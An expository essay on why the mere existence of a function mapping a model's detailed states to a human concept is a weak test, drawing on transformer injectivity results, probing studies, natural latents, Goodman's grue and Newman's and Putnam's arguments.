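# Why it is not enough that a human concept can be defined from a finer-grained model

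## Fine states, human concepts and the functions between them

In the loosest sense, a human concept is definable from an AI system's model of the world if some function maps every detailed state of the model to the correct value of the concept. Definability is one proposed test for whether human concepts are still present in the model of an AI system that represents the world in more detail than people do. For example, people may want to know whether a diamond is in a vault. The system guarding the vault may track the room through millions of numbers, none of which is labeled "diamond". If the concept is somewhere among those numbers, people can hope to extract it. However, definability is a weak test because almost any detailed model passes it.

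In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about what they observe but explain it with different hidden variables. Alice wants a guarantee that her variable is a function of Bob's variables, whatever they are, as long as his account for all the dependence between two observed parts of the world. Wentworth and Lorell prove that she has this guarantee exactly when her own variable also accounts for that dependence and can be recovered from either part alone. The temperature of a gas comes close to meeting both conditions, because any sizeable chunk of the gas is enough to determine it and distant chunks are nearly independent once it is known. The theorem guarantees translation only in the sense that a function exists. Wentworth and Lorell add that the agents would still have to work out which words refer to which variables.

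Researchers can observe a neural network's detailed states directly. As Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction*, they can already account for all of the network's behaviour in terms of vectors and weights, and can measure these with a precision that nobody has for brains or economies. But they lack a link from those numbers to anything a person would recognise.

A fine state is a set of values, one for every variable in the more detailed model. For a neural network, that can mean all its activations (the numbers its units take) on one input. A human concept is a way people sort situations, and we can treat it as a variable with a few values, such as yes or no for whether the diamond is in the vault. A readout is a function that takes a fine state and returns a value of the human concept. Researchers often learn readouts from labelled examples, and they call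 a readout learned this way a probe.

### Sorting situations into cells

Three on/off switches make a model small enough to write out in full. With 1 for on and 0 for off there are eight fine states, and the concept "at least two are on" sorts them into two cells:

- yes: 110, 101, 011, 111
- no: 000, 100, 010, 001

The fine states also sort situations, into eight cells with one setting each. One sorting refines another if it never groups two situations that the other separates. The eight-cell sorting refines the concept's two-cell sorting, but the two-cell sorting doesn't refine the eight-cell one, because it groups 110 with 011. Sometimes neither sorting refines the other. For example, "the first switch is on" groups 100 with 111, which "at least two are on" separates, and it separates 110 from 011, which "at least two are on" groups.

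List (2022), in *Levels of Description and Levels of Reality*, applies this picture to the sciences, with physics, biology and psychology each partitioning the possibilities differently. He takes refinement from the philosopher David Lewis, who called it inclusion of subject matters, and notes that it gives only a partial order, so biology and geology may both be coarser than physics without either being coarser than the other. Similarly, an AI system's fine states could refine both human categories and the summary variables the system uses, without either of those refining the other.

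A panel of twenty switches has 2<sup>20</sup> = 1,048,576 fine states. The concept "at least 11 are on" holds in 431,910 of these and fails in 616,666. The two groups are unequal in size because the 184,756 states with exactly ten switches on all count as "no".

### Mere definability

Write c(s) for the value of the concept in fine state s. Mere definability is the condition that there is a readout r with

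r(s) = c(s) for every fine state s,

and with no limit on what r is like. The notation c(s) already assumes that the fine state settles the concept. Suppose it did not, and two situations shared a fine state but differed on the concept. A readout has only the fine state to go on, so it would return the same value for both and be wrong about one of them. A correct readout therefore exists only if the fine states refine the concept. And if they do refine it, all the situations with a given fine state have the same concept value, which the readout can simply return. Mere definability and refinement are the same condition.

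A concept fails the test only if the model leaves out something the concept depends on. Suppose a model records the first nineteen switches and omits the twentieth. In 92,378 of its 524,288 states, exactly ten of the nineteen are on, so whether the total reaches 11 depends on the missing switch and no readout can recover the answer. In all the other states a readout still works. Adding the twentieth switch to the fine state fixes the problem, but Butterfield (2011), in *Emergence, Reduction and Supervenience*, warns that this kind of repair is nearly always available. Philosophers often claim that a thing's large-scale properties depend on its microscopic ones without listing the microscopic ones, and the claim becomes trivially true if the list may grow to cover whatever turns up. Anyone who claims that a concept is definable from an AI system's model should likewise state which variables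 make up the fine state, such as the activations in one layer, the activations in all layers, or the input as well.

Philosophers call this dependence supervenience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sums it up with the slogan "there cannot be an A-difference without a B-difference". Here, A is the concept and B is the fine state. In *Definability and Interpolation in Philosophy*, van Benthem (2026) finds the same structure in the logic of questions, where a set of questions implies another question if the answers to the set determine the answer to the other. The twenty questions of the form "is this switch on?" imply "are at least 11 on?", whether or not anyone has counted.

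### A function, a formula, an algorithm

The word "definable" suggests more than dependence. People who ask for a definition generally expect something they can write down, and expect to be able to apply it. Those are further claims, and they need separate names:

- Existence: some function takes each fine state to the value of the concept. This is mere definability.
- Expressibility: some formula in a given language picks out the fine states in which the concept holds.
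- Computability: some algorithm takes a fine state and returns the value of the concept.

All of these hold for the twenty switches. The function exists, the sentence "there are eleven different switches, each of which is on" expresses it, and a program can compute it by counting the switches that are on.

One famous theorem can make the agreement between existence and expressibility look general. Evert Beth proved it in 1953 for first-order logic, the standard formal language with "and", "or", "not" and the quantifiers "every" and "some", which range over objects. Take a theory T whose vocabulary consists of some basic terms and one further predicate P. A model of T, in the logician's sense, is a structure in which T is true. T defines P implicitly if any two of its models that have the same objects, and agree on the basic terms, also agree on P. T defines P explicitly if there is a formula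 φ(x) in the basic terms alone such that T implies

∀x (P(x) ↔ φ(x)).

An explicit definition also gives an implicit one, because φ fixes P once the basic terms have their meanings. Beth proved the converse, that whenever T defines P implicitly, such a formula exists. Van Benthem notes that supervenience has the same form as implicit definability. If Beth's theorem applied everywhere, anything that supervened on the physical facts would have a physical definition.

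That was unwelcome to philosophers who held that mental facts depend wholly on physical facts and yet have no definition in physical terms. Hellman and Thompson's *Physicalism* (1975) was the first work to spell out the threat, as far as Butterfield and Isham know (*On the Emergence of Time in Quantum Gravity*, 1999). Hellman and Thompson also gave a reply, which Butterfield sets out in detail and endorses. Beth's theorem concerns the class of all models of a first-order theory. Any such theory rich enough to contain arithmetic has non-standard models, with extra "numbers" beyond 0, 1, 2, ..., and a reasonable account of what is scientifically possible would leave those models out. The theorem does not cover the class that remains, so physical facts may determine other facts that have no definition in physical terms.

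Their clearest example, in a 1977 paper, is truth in arithmetic. Every sentence of arithmetic can be given its own code number. The standard meanings of "zero", "successor", "plus" and "times" determine which sentences are true, so there is a function that takes each sentence's code number to true or false. Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic defines this function. No algorithm computes it either.

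On a panel with any finite number of switches, the positions of the switches determine whether most are on, and a program can find the answer by counting. But no single first-order formula is right for panels of every size ("most" is a standard example of a quantifier that first-order logic lacks). Beth's theorem does not apply, because no first-order theory has all the finite panels, and nothing else, as its models. This concept therefore has an algorithm but no formula in the given language. The reverse is also possible, since a formula of arithmetic expresses that a given program eventually halts, but Alan Turing proved that no algorithm decides this for every program.

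The same gap appears in database theory. A set of stored results, or views, determines a query if any two databases with the same views give the same answer to it. *Datalog Rewritings of Regular Path Queries using Views* (2015) distinguishes this from being able to write the query in terms of the views in a particular language, or to compute it with given computing resources. *Some Model Theory of Guarded Negation* (2020) reports a result of Nash, Segoufin and Vianu that, for one class of queries, the views can determine the answer on every finite database even though no first-order formula over the views gives it. The same paper proves that suitable queries in the guarded negation fragment, a restricted part of first-order logic, do have such a formula whenever the views determine them.

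List argues by counting that gaps of this kind are the rule. If there are infinitely many fine states, there are uncountably many sets of them, but a language has only countably many sentences, so almost every set has no description. This seems right about arbitrary sets, but a concept such as "the diamond is in the vault" is not a set picked at random, so it may still have a description. The argument also does not apply directly to a network on a digital computer, which has finitely many fine states, because a formula could in principle list every state in which the concept holds.

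For such a network, the problem is the definition's length, which Beth's theorem does not limit. Butterfield remarks that if a definition may be "a billion pages long", nobody can be sure that none exists. Van Benthem suggests that an explicit definition matters for reduction only if people can grasp and manipulate it, which would require limits on its complexity.

### The selection question and the attribution question

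Suppose that the function does exist, with a manageable formula and a fast algorithm to go with it. People may still not know which function it is. The selection question is which of the many readouts that fit the labelled cases is the intended one. If labels covered every fine state there would be nothing to select, since only one function agrees with c everywhere, but nobody has labels for every fine state. Imagine that people label a thousand settings of the twenty switches and that, because of how they chose the settings, switch 7 is on in exactly those where at least 11 are on. Then "switch 7 is on" fits every label. The intended readout exists too, and its existence does nothing to single it out. (Nelson Goodman's invented predicate "grue", which agrees with "green" on every case examined so far, is the classic specimen.)

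More labels would help where people can supply them. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines a variable as latent for an agent if the agent has no immediate access to it, and notes that developers cannot give direct feedback on answers about variables latent for them. Those cases matter most in eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a system to report what its model represents but people cannot observe.

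The attribution question is whether the model or the readout computes the concept. For example, two systems could both watch the panel and store the twenty positions. One also keeps a running count and acts when the count reaches 11, while the other stores only the positions, as a photograph would. A readout that adds up the stored positions is correct for both systems, but with the second, all the counting happens in the readout.

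Hu, Jayant and colleagues (2026), in *Communication Complexity of Universal Features*, study a problem with this structure. An encoder must compress a data point before anyone has chosen which function of it to ask about, and a decoder must later evaluate any function from a known family. Keeping the raw data point would work for every function but would compress nothing. They prove that a number of bits proportional to d* log(1/ε) is enough, where ε is the permitted error rate and d*, the dual VC dimension, measures how rich the family is. The decoder receives both the compressed data and the function to evaluate, so its success shows that the encoder kept enough information, but the concept was supplied separately. Hu and colleagues name probing pretrained models as one application, and the same doubt arises there about what a successful probe has found.

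Answering one of these questions does not necessarily answer the other. The panel's designer could give us the correct readout for the photograph, which would settle selection, but the model would still contain no count. Or a system might use both a running count and a separate record of switch 7. The model would then supply either concept, and we could not tell from the thousand labels which one a probe had picked up.

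## Why a defining function almost always exists

The case for expecting a readout in any detailed model runs as follows:

1. If no two situations that differ in the concept share a fine state, a correct readout exists.
2. A detailed model rarely gives two different situations the same fine state.
3. So a correct readout nearly always exists.

The first premise, that refinement implies mere definability, is one half of the equivalence between the two. If all situations with the same fine state share a concept value, the readout can be a table that lists that value for each fine state. This holds regardless of what the concept is about or how the model works.

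The second premise depends on the model. The best evidence for it comes from transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models.

### Transformers keep different prompts apart

A transformer reads a prompt as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for every token. Two prompts collide if they produce exactly the same numbers. Several steps inside a transformer can give the same output for different inputs, which could cause collisions. For example, layer normalisation rescales a list to a standard average and spread, so two lists that differ only in scale and offset can come out the same.

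However, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that collisions have probability zero in standard language models. Their result concerns the last-token state, which is the list of numbers that the final layer computes for the last token of the prompt. They make four assumptions:

- Every component of the network is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness.
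- The vocabulary and the maximum prompt length are finite.
- The initial weights come from a random distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian.
- Training consists of a finite number of gradient descent steps (small changes to the weights that reduce the error), with step sizes between 0 and 1.

The proof starts with two different prompts, p and q. Write θ for the network's weights and a(p; θ) for the last-token state, and let

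h(θ) = ‖a(p; θ) − a(q; θ)‖².

The prompts p and q collide exactly when h(θ) = 0. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a curve on a sheet of paper has no area. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out "zero everywhere" by constructing one setting of the weights that separates p from q. Random initial weights therefore have zero probability of making p and q collide. There are only finitely many pairs of prompts, so the probability that any pair collides is also zero. They also show that training keeps this probability at zero, because a gradient descent step cannot map a region with volume into a set with no volume.

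Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a related result for untrained transformers that covers all the activations in a layer and allows infinitely many possible prompts. They show, layer by layer, that two different prompts could produce the same activations only if some randomly drawn weight took one exact value, which has probability zero. They need different prompts to produce different activations, a property called injectivity, for a theorem about causal abstraction, and they caution that other networks may lack it. For example, the ReLU, a common component, turns every negative number into zero, and a narrow layer can discard information.

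Both proofs treat weights and activations as real numbers with unlimited precision, but computers round. Von Strauss (2025) points out in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* that rounded weights lie on a finite grid, where arguments about volume no longer apply. Rounding can even make collisions certain. GPT-2 Small, an early language model, accepts up to 1,024 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257, which gives about 2<sup>15,992</sup> full-length prompts. Its last-token state has 768 numbers of 16 bits each, so it can take at most 2<sup>12,288</sup> values. Some prompts must therefore share a last-token state, although those prompts may all be gibberish.

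Different realistic prompts seem to produce different internal states. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-token states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no collision in any model or layer. They counted two states as colliding if the distance between them was below 0.000001. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance was 0.001 in the first layer and 0.620 in the last. They then added every possible next token to each of the ten prompts with the closest states. By their count, this gave more than 343 billion pairs per model, and they again found no collision.

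Von Strauss also found no collisions in LLaMA-3 and Qwen models, either at full precision or after rounding the activations to 8 bits. Rounding to 4 bits produced a few collisions, mostly in deeper layers. This fits the fact that rounding cannot merge any states if it moves each one by less than half the smallest distance between any two.

Nikolaou and colleagues also developed an algorithm that recovers a prompt from its activations. The activations at each position depend only on the tokens up to that position, so the algorithm recovers one token at a time, trying candidates until the computed activations match the observed ones. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from the activations of GPT-2 Small, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average. It needs the activations at every position. In theory, the activations at the last position alone determine the prompt, but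 they leave recovering it efficiently from those alone to future work.

The second premise is therefore well supported for transformers, as long as "situation" means "prompt". If the text of a prompt determines the value of a concept, some function of the activations gives that value, except where rounding gives different prompts the same activations.

### The raw input passes too

The same argument applies to a system that stores the prompt and does nothing else. Different prompts give different stored prompts, so every concept that the prompt settles is definable from the copy. This matters for the attribution question, whether the model supplies the concept or the readout does the work. Write F for the map from prompts to activations. If F never merges two prompts, we can write a readout for any concept c as

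r(s) = c(F<sup>−1</sup>(s)).

The readout reverses the network's computation to recover the original text, then computes the concept from that text. It would be just as correct if the network had left the text unchanged.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, make this point about probes for grammar. Researchers had trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of BERT, a language model, and often took success as a sign that BERT had learned some grammar. Pimentel and colleagues measure what the activations reveal by mutual information, the amount by which seeing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Processing a sentence cannot add information about its grammar. If no two sentences have the same activations, processing doesn't remove any either, so BERT's activations contain exactly as much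 information about parts of speech as the sentence does.

Pimentel and colleagues conclude that, in terms of information, a representation that encodes grammar is no different from a probe that learns grammar for itself. They therefore recommend using the most accurate probe available, however complex, because it gives the best estimate of the information present. This seems right if the goal is to measure information. But someone who wants to know what the network has computed needs a different measure, and Pimentel and colleagues themselves call for a more formal definition of "ease of extraction".

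They also compared BERT with a control that gives each word the same list of numbers in every sentence. For parts of speech, their estimates for BERT were higher in only five of eleven languages. For grammatical relations between words, BERT did better in every language, but by at most 12%. A probe can therefore score well mainly because most of the answer can be predicted from the words themselves.

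A defining function exists even for an untrained network. The theorems of Sutter and colleagues and of Nikolaou and colleagues both apply to networks with random initial weights. Suppose each prompt makes a true or false claim about arithmetic. Whether the claim is true depends only on the prompt, so some function maps the activations of a random transformer to the right answer for every prompt. The existence of this function does not show that the transformer can do arithmetic.

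Scrambling the stored information doesn't affect the result either. Suppose the system stores a code number instead of the positions of the twenty switches, with a different code assigned at random to each of the 1,048,576 settings. No part of the code need correspond to any one switch, and settings that differ in a single switch can have unrelated codes. A readout for "at least 11 are on" still exists, since it can look up the setting for each code and count the switches that are on. The same is true of any other reversible scrambling, including encryption, even though undoing the encryption without the key may be infeasible.

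Passing the test thus shows that the model contains enough information to recover the distinction, but not that the model represents the distinction explicitly or that anything in the model depends on it.

### Where the test fails

The test does rule out some models. The clearest failures occur at bottlenecks, narrow points in a model that can preserve only some of the distinctions in the input. Sevetlidis (2026) shows in *Bayes-Sufficient Representations in Supervised Learning* that, when each input has a single best prediction, a representation allows optimal prediction exactly when it distinguishes any two inputs whose best predictions differ. A model can therefore do its task optimally while merging situations that people would want to tell apart.

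Sevetlidis's main example has two hidden variables, a sign S (plus or minus) and a level T from 1 to 5. If the sign is plus, the outcome is 1 with probability 0.55, 0.65, 0.75, 0.85 or 0.95 for levels 1 to 5. If it is minus, the probability falls from 0.45 to 0.05 as the level rises. Guessing the outcome requires only S, but stating its probability also requires T. A representation that keeps only S therefore gives guesses as accurate as one that keeps both variables, but no readout can recover T from it.

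Sevetlidis then trained neural networks on noisy observations of the two variables. Some networks learned to classify by sign and others to give the probability, and each had either a narrow or a wide layer. He then froze each network and trained probes on it. The scores are averages over 30 runs, and guessing would give an accuracy of 0.200 on T.

| Network | Probe accuracy for S | Probe accuracy for T |
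|---|---|---|
| Classification, narrow | 1.000 | 0.200 |
| Classification, wide | 1.000 | 0.313 |
| Probability, narrow | 0.999 | 0.276 |
| Probability, wide | 1.000 | 0.476 |
| Untrained, wide | 0.860 | 0.347 |

The probe could not recover the level from the narrow classifier. The untrained network did better on T than either classifier, which suggests training to classify made the level harder to recover.

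Another experiment used photographs of 277 species in 40 families from iNaturalist, a collection of nature images. In networks trained to recognise only the family, a probe identified the species with an accuracy of 0.315 from a 64-number layer and 0.429 from a 512-number layer. The accuracy was 0.542 from a 512-number layer in a network trained on species.

Sevetlidis warns that a failed probe may mean that the information is absent, or only that the probe could not reach it. This matters here because definability allows any readout. Even a set of 64 numbers can easily be different for each of the 12,742 photographs in the experiment, and if it is, a table that lists the species for each set is a correct readout. So the low scores show that species became harder to extract, not that definability failed. Definability does fail for the representation that keeps only S, because it gives all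 five levels the same fine state.

A limit on the number of bits does force a model to merge situations. Hu and colleagues, who gave the earlier upper bound on the bits needed for a family of concepts, also give a lower bound. For any family there are inputs for which an encoding needs at least (1 − h(ε))d* bits to answer every question in the family with an error rate of at most ε. Here h(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε), and d* is the largest number of questions in the family whose answers can occur in every combination. For twenty switches, the questions "is this switch on?" have d* = 20. At an error rate of 10% the bound is 10.6 bits, so if all settings are equally likely, a ten-bit encoding must get at least one of the questions wrong more than 10% of the time. A single bit is enough to answer "are at least 11 on?" if the encoder was built for that question.

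A model can also be more detailed than a person's description in one respect and still leave out a level of description that people care about. Suppose every switch that is on draws the same current, and a system has to predict how much electricity the panel uses. It may track the current to ten decimal places and still represent only how many switches are on. The concept "at least 11 are on" is definable from this model, but "switch 7 is on" is not. Among the 184,756 settings with exactly ten switches on, switch 7 is on in half and off in half. The best possible rule for guessing its position is to answer "on" when more than ten switches are on, which is right in about 59% of all settings.

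Other concepts depend on facts outside the model. Whether the diamond in the vault is stolen depends on who owned it and how it changed hands, and a model of every atom in the room might not include those facts. The injectivity theorems don't help here because they concern different prompts, and two situations in the world can produce the same prompt. Likewise, if a thief replaces the diamond with a copy that looks identical on camera, a network that receives only the video has the same activations in both cases, so no readout can distinguish them. A readout might distinguish them if the network also received readings from a scale.

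Vague concepts cause a different problem. The test compares a readout with c(s), the correct value of the concept, but "the vault is well guarded" may have no correct value for some arrangements of guards and locks. People can set a precise threshold, add a third value for borderline cases, or apply the test only to clear cases. Each choice gives a different function, and each function may be definable. The difficulty is deciding what the right answer would be, and a more detailed model wouldn't remove it.

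Mere definability is therefore necessary for extracting a concept, whether with a probe, a trained reporter or by reading the numbers. If developers found two situations that differ in the concept but have the same fine-grained state, they would know that they need another sensor, a wider layer or a different set of variables. But they would have to find the pair, since a low probe score does not show that one exists.

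### Natural latents

So far the argument has taken a particular model and asked what it merges. The result of Wentworth and Lorell about Alice and Bob covers every model of a certain kind, including models nobody has examined. Call the two observed parts of the world X₁ and X₂, and the agents' hidden variables latents. The two conditions on Alice's latent are:

- Mediation: a latent mediates between X₁ and X₂ if they are independent once its value is known.
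- Redundancy: a latent is redundant if X₁ alone determines it and X₂ alone also determines it.

A natural latent has both properties. The main theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant variable.

When the variables take finitely many values, a short argument shows why. Let M be a mediator and V a redundant variable, so that V = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. Suppose that when M has the value m, V could still be either v or w. Since X₁ and X₂ are independent given m,

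P(f₁(X₁) = v and f₂(X₂) = w | m) = P(f₁(X₁) = v | m) × P(f₂(X₂) = w | m).

Both factors on the right are positive, so there is some chance that f₁(X₁) is v while f₂(X₂) is w. This is impossible because the two functions always agree. Hence V can take only one value once M is known, so V is a function of M.

If Alice's latent is natural, it is redundant. Bob's latent mediates by assumption, so it determines hers.

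The converse relies on Bob's freedom to choose his latent. He can use X₁ itself, because X₁ and X₂ are independent given X₁. If Alice wants her latent to be a function of Bob's whatever he chooses, it must therefore be a function of X₁. Bob could equally choose X₂, so it must be a function of X₂ as well. This makes her latent redundant, and since Wentworth and Lorell already require it to mediate, it is natural. The proof therefore relies on a copy of the raw data being an acceptable latent for Bob, so the theorem's guarantee applies even if Bob has only stored what he observed.

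Exact natural latents are rare, so Wentworth and Lorell prove an approximate version and illustrate it with a coin. Carol considers every value of the coin's bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips the coin 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two batches are independent given the bias, so the bias mediates exactly between them. The majority result is nearly redundant, because the second batch usually has the same majority as the first.

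"Nearly" can be made precise with conditional entropy, the average uncertainty that remains about one variable once another is known. It is measured in bits, and a fair coin flip has one bit of uncertainty. Wentworth and Lorell calculate that someone who has seen only the second batch has 0.058 bits of uncertainty left about the first majority. A rough check gives the same answer. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03, so the majority is in doubt only if the bias is within 0.03 of one half, which has a probability of about 0.06. In those cases the uncertainty is around one bit, so the average is about 0.06 bits.

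The theorem adds the error in mediation, which is zero, to twice the error in redundancy. The bias therefore determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits. (Keeping the two redundancy errors separate halves the bound, since the first batch determines its own majority exactly.)

Low conditional entropy limits uncertainty only on average. In Carol's case, the uncertainty is concentrated in the few coins that are almost fair, where even the best readout does little better than guessing. Similarly, a bound of 0.01 bits on the conditional entropy of "the diamond is in the vault" would allow complete uncertainty in 1% of situations, and those might be the ones where someone has tampered with the camera.

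The theorem also doesn't limit how much computation the function requires. Suppose Alice and Bob both have two sharp photographs of the twenty switches, which differ only in random specks. The list of switch positions is a natural latent, because it can be read from each photograph and the specks are independent. Bob's latent must therefore determine the positions, and with them whether at least 11 switches are on. But Bob may store the setting under its shuffled code number, which mediates just as well as the list. The function the theorem guarantees Alice is then a table with 1,048,576 rows.

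Wentworth and Lorell expect a variety of systems to settle on natural latents anyway, because a natural latent contains the least information that still mediates. A system that has to pass its predictions through a narrow channel should therefore tend to use one. This intuition isn't part of the theorem, but it seems plausible. However, a narrow channel gives Bob no reason to prefer the list of positions, which Alice could read, over the shuffled code, because both take up twenty bits.

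## Grue-like functions and how many there are

Even when the fine states determine a concept, people who want to extract it must still find the right readout, mainly from labelled examples. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, the philosopher Nelson Goodman used an invented colour word, "grue", to show why examples are not enough without some prior view about which concepts to expect.

### Green and grue

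The definition of grue uses a future time t, such as the start of 2036. An object is grue if someone examines it before t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. An object doesn't have to change colour to be grue. If all emeralds are grue, the ones people examine before t are green, and the rest have been blue all along.

Suppose t is still in the future and every emerald examined so far is green. Each of them is then also grue, so the evidence contains as many instances of "all emeralds are grue" as of "all emeralds are green", and no exceptions to either. But the two generalisations give different predictions for the first new emerald examined after t. Waiting until t would settle the matter for this version of grue, but a later t gives another version.

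Goodman wanted to know which generalisations gain support from their instances. If one piece of copper conducts electricity, that is some evidence that the next piece will, but if one man in a room is a third son, that is no evidence that the next man is. Both generalisations have the form "all A are B", so the difference must come from the predicates. Goodman called a predicate projectible if people can legitimately extend it from examined cases to new ones. The puzzle is to say why "green" is projectible and "grue" is not.

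### A rival to "at least 11 are on"

The same construction works for the twenty switches. Suppose people have correctly labelled 1,000 settings, and recall that c(s) is the value of "at least 11 are on" in setting s. Define a readout g by

g(s) = c(s) if s is one of the labelled settings, and the opposite of c(s) otherwise.

Here "labelled" plays the same role as "examined before t" in the definition of grue. The readout g is right about all 1,000 labelled settings and wrong about the other 1,047,576, so comparing it with the labels cannot reveal its errors.

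Some rivals to the intended concept are short, which makes them harder to dismiss as contrived than g, which can't be written down without the list of labelled settings. For example, "at least 11 but no more than 16 are on" differs from the intended concept only in the 1,351 settings with 17 or more switches on. If people choose 1,000 settings at random, there is about a 28% chance that they miss all 1,351. The rival then fits every label, and it gives the right answer for about 99.87% of all settings. Its mistakes are all in the settings with the most switches on, which would be serious if people wanted to use the readout to spot overloads.

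### How many readouts fit the labels

A yes/no concept assigns "yes" or "no" to each of the 1,048,576 fine states. There are two choices for each state, so there are 2<sup>1,048,576</sup> concepts, a number with 315,653 digits. A label fixes the choice for one state and leaves the others free. After n labels, the number of readouts that still fit is

2<sup>1,048,576 − n</sup>.

For 1,000 labels, 2<sup>1,047,576</sup> candidates remain, a number with 315,352 digits. This is the case even though the labels eliminate all but one in every 2<sup>1,000</sup> candidates.

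Hardly any of these readouts resemble the intended concept. Picking a fitting readout at random is equivalent to labelling each unlabelled setting by coin flip, so more than 99.99% of the fitting readouts give the correct label for between 49.8% and 50.2% of those settings.

More labels reduce the number of readouts that fit, but they don't help determine the answer at an unlabelled setting. Take any unlabelled setting u, and pair each fitting readout with the one that differs from it only at u. One member of each pair returns "yes" at u, so exactly half of the fitting readouts do, whatever the labels were. Someone who gives every readout equal weight should think "yes" and "no" equally likely at u, both before and after seeing the labels. Even when all but one of the 1,048,576 settings have labels, two readouts fit, and they return different answers at the remaining one.

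Labels give information about new cases only if people, or their learning algorithm, favour some readouts over others from the start. Machine learning researchers call this preference an inductive bias. Yudkowsky, in *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words*, illustrates it with an example adapted from a textbook by Tom Mitchell. A learner has to work out which days are good for tennis from the sky, temperature, humidity and wind. The sky has three possible values and the others have two each, which gives 24 kinds of day and 2<sup>24</sup> = 16,777,216 possible concepts. A restricted learner can only require a particular value for each attribute or ignore it. Counting the concept that rejects every day, this learner has 109 concepts to choose from, and if each label halves the candidates, seven labels are enough to identify the right one. However, the restricted learner cannot represent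 "the sky is sunny or the air is warm".

For twenty switches, the same restriction leaves 3<sup>20</sup> + 1 = 3,486,784,402 concepts, which 32 well-chosen labels could narrow to one. But "at least 11 are on" is not among them, because it doesn't require any particular switch to be on. A better restriction allows only concepts determined by how many switches are on. There are 2<sup>21</sup> = 2,097,152 of these, and 21 labels, one for each number from 0 to 20, single out the intended one. This restriction would exclude "switch 7 is on", so it helps only someone who already knows what kind of concept to look for.

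With forty switches there would be more than a trillion settings, and 2 to the power of that number of concepts. There could never be enough evidence to work through so many, so Yudkowsky concludes that learning "is nearly all inductive bias". Inductive bias does seem to be what removes most of the candidates, but it doesn't follow that every bias is good. A probe that always finds some rule for its labels may have found "no more than 16".

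### Newman's objection to Russell

Philosophers encountered the problem of surplus functions before Goodman did. In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell argued that people can know the structure of the world beyond their perceptions but nothing of its intrinsic character. Newman (1928) replied in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* that such knowledge would amount to almost nothing.

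Two systems have the same structure if you can match their members one to one so that members related in either system correspond to related members in the other. For example, a drawing might have a dot for each person in a group and a line between two dots if those two people know each other. The drawing has the same structure as the group, even though being joined by a line is a different relation from knowing someone.

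If, as Russell claimed, people know only the structure of the unperceived world, they can say only that some relation R gives it a certain structure W. Newman points out that this is true of any collection with the right number of members. We can match the members with the dots in a drawing of W in any way, and count two members as related if a line joins their dots. The collection then has structure W under that relation. So people who know only that such a relation exists know only how many things there are.

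Suppose an engineer says that a system contains a counter for the panel, meaning only that some relation arranges 21 of its internal states in a sequence. Every system with at least 21 states meets this condition, because any 21 states can be put in some order. The claim becomes informative if the engineer specifies the relation, for instance by saying that state B follows state A if turning on one more switch moves the system from A to B.

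Definability has the same weakness because it asserts that a function exists without restricting what the function can be. In both cases, someone can build what the claim requires from the thing it is supposed to capture, using the drawing of W for Russell's claim or a table of correct answers for definability. But definability requires more than Russell's claim does. The concept already has a value in each fine state, so only one function is right everywhere, and a readout can fail, as it does when the model omits the twentieth switch. In Russell's claim, nothing determines which object goes with which dot. Newman's objection therefore applies in full only to a weaker test, which asks whether people can match an AI system's states to human concepts in any way at all.

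Newman also considered whether Russell could exclude artificial relations by requiring R to be real rather than fictitious, where a fictitious relation is just a list of the pairs it holds between. Newman takes four events named a, α, β and γ, and a structure in which the first is related to each of the others. The relation "denoted by letters of different alphabets" produces this structure, and it is trivial, but it isn't just a list. Russell would then have to require R to be important as well. Newman found no criterion for importance among relations when people know only where they hold, and he thought it absurd to treat importance as a basic, unanalysable feature of the world. He saw only one way out, which was for people to know the relation directly. He suggested "causal proximity", but this would mean admitting that people know more than structure.

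### Putnam's permutation argument

Hilary Putnam's argument concerns how words get their meanings. The easiest version, as PhilPapers' *The Model Theoretic Argument* summarises it, rearranges the objects that words refer to. In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Putnam uses the sentence "a cat is on a mat". In any possible world where a cat is on a mat and a cherry is on a tree, he makes "cat" refer to cherries and "mat" refer to trees. He chooses referents in the other worlds so that the sentence is true in exactly the same worlds as before.

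The general method is as follows. An interpretation I gives each name a an object I(a) and each predicate P a set of objects I(P). Let π be a permutation, a rule that swaps the objects around without losing or merging any. Define a new interpretation by

I′(a) = π(I(a)) and I′(P) = {π(x) : x is in I(P)}.

The object I(a) is in the set I(P) exactly when I′(a) is in I′(P), so "a is P" keeps its truth value. The same holds for relations, and "every" and "some" still range over the same objects. Every sentence of the language therefore keeps its truth value.

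A panel has three switches, and only the first is on. Under the new interpretation, "the first switch" refers to the second switch, and "on" applies only to the second switch. "The first switch is on" is still true, even though the switch it now describes is off in the ordinary sense. If a language has a name for each of twenty switches, the switches can be permuted in 20! ways, about 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup>, and each permutation gives a different interpretation with the same true sentences.

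Putnam offered the result as a reduction to absurdity of metaphysical realism, on which even a theory that passes every possible test might be false, as PhilPapers notes. He did not conclude that "cat" might really refer to cherries. Nor did he reject every view called realism. *Realism and Reason* describes one kind as an empirical theory that helps to explain why scientific theories tend to converge. *Models and Reality* (Putnam 1980) begins from the logician Thoralf Skolem and his "relativity of set-theoretic notions", but Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, thinks the argument needs no deep theorem, only the fact that a rearranged copy of a model makes the same sentences true. Lewis credits Newman with anticipating the argument.

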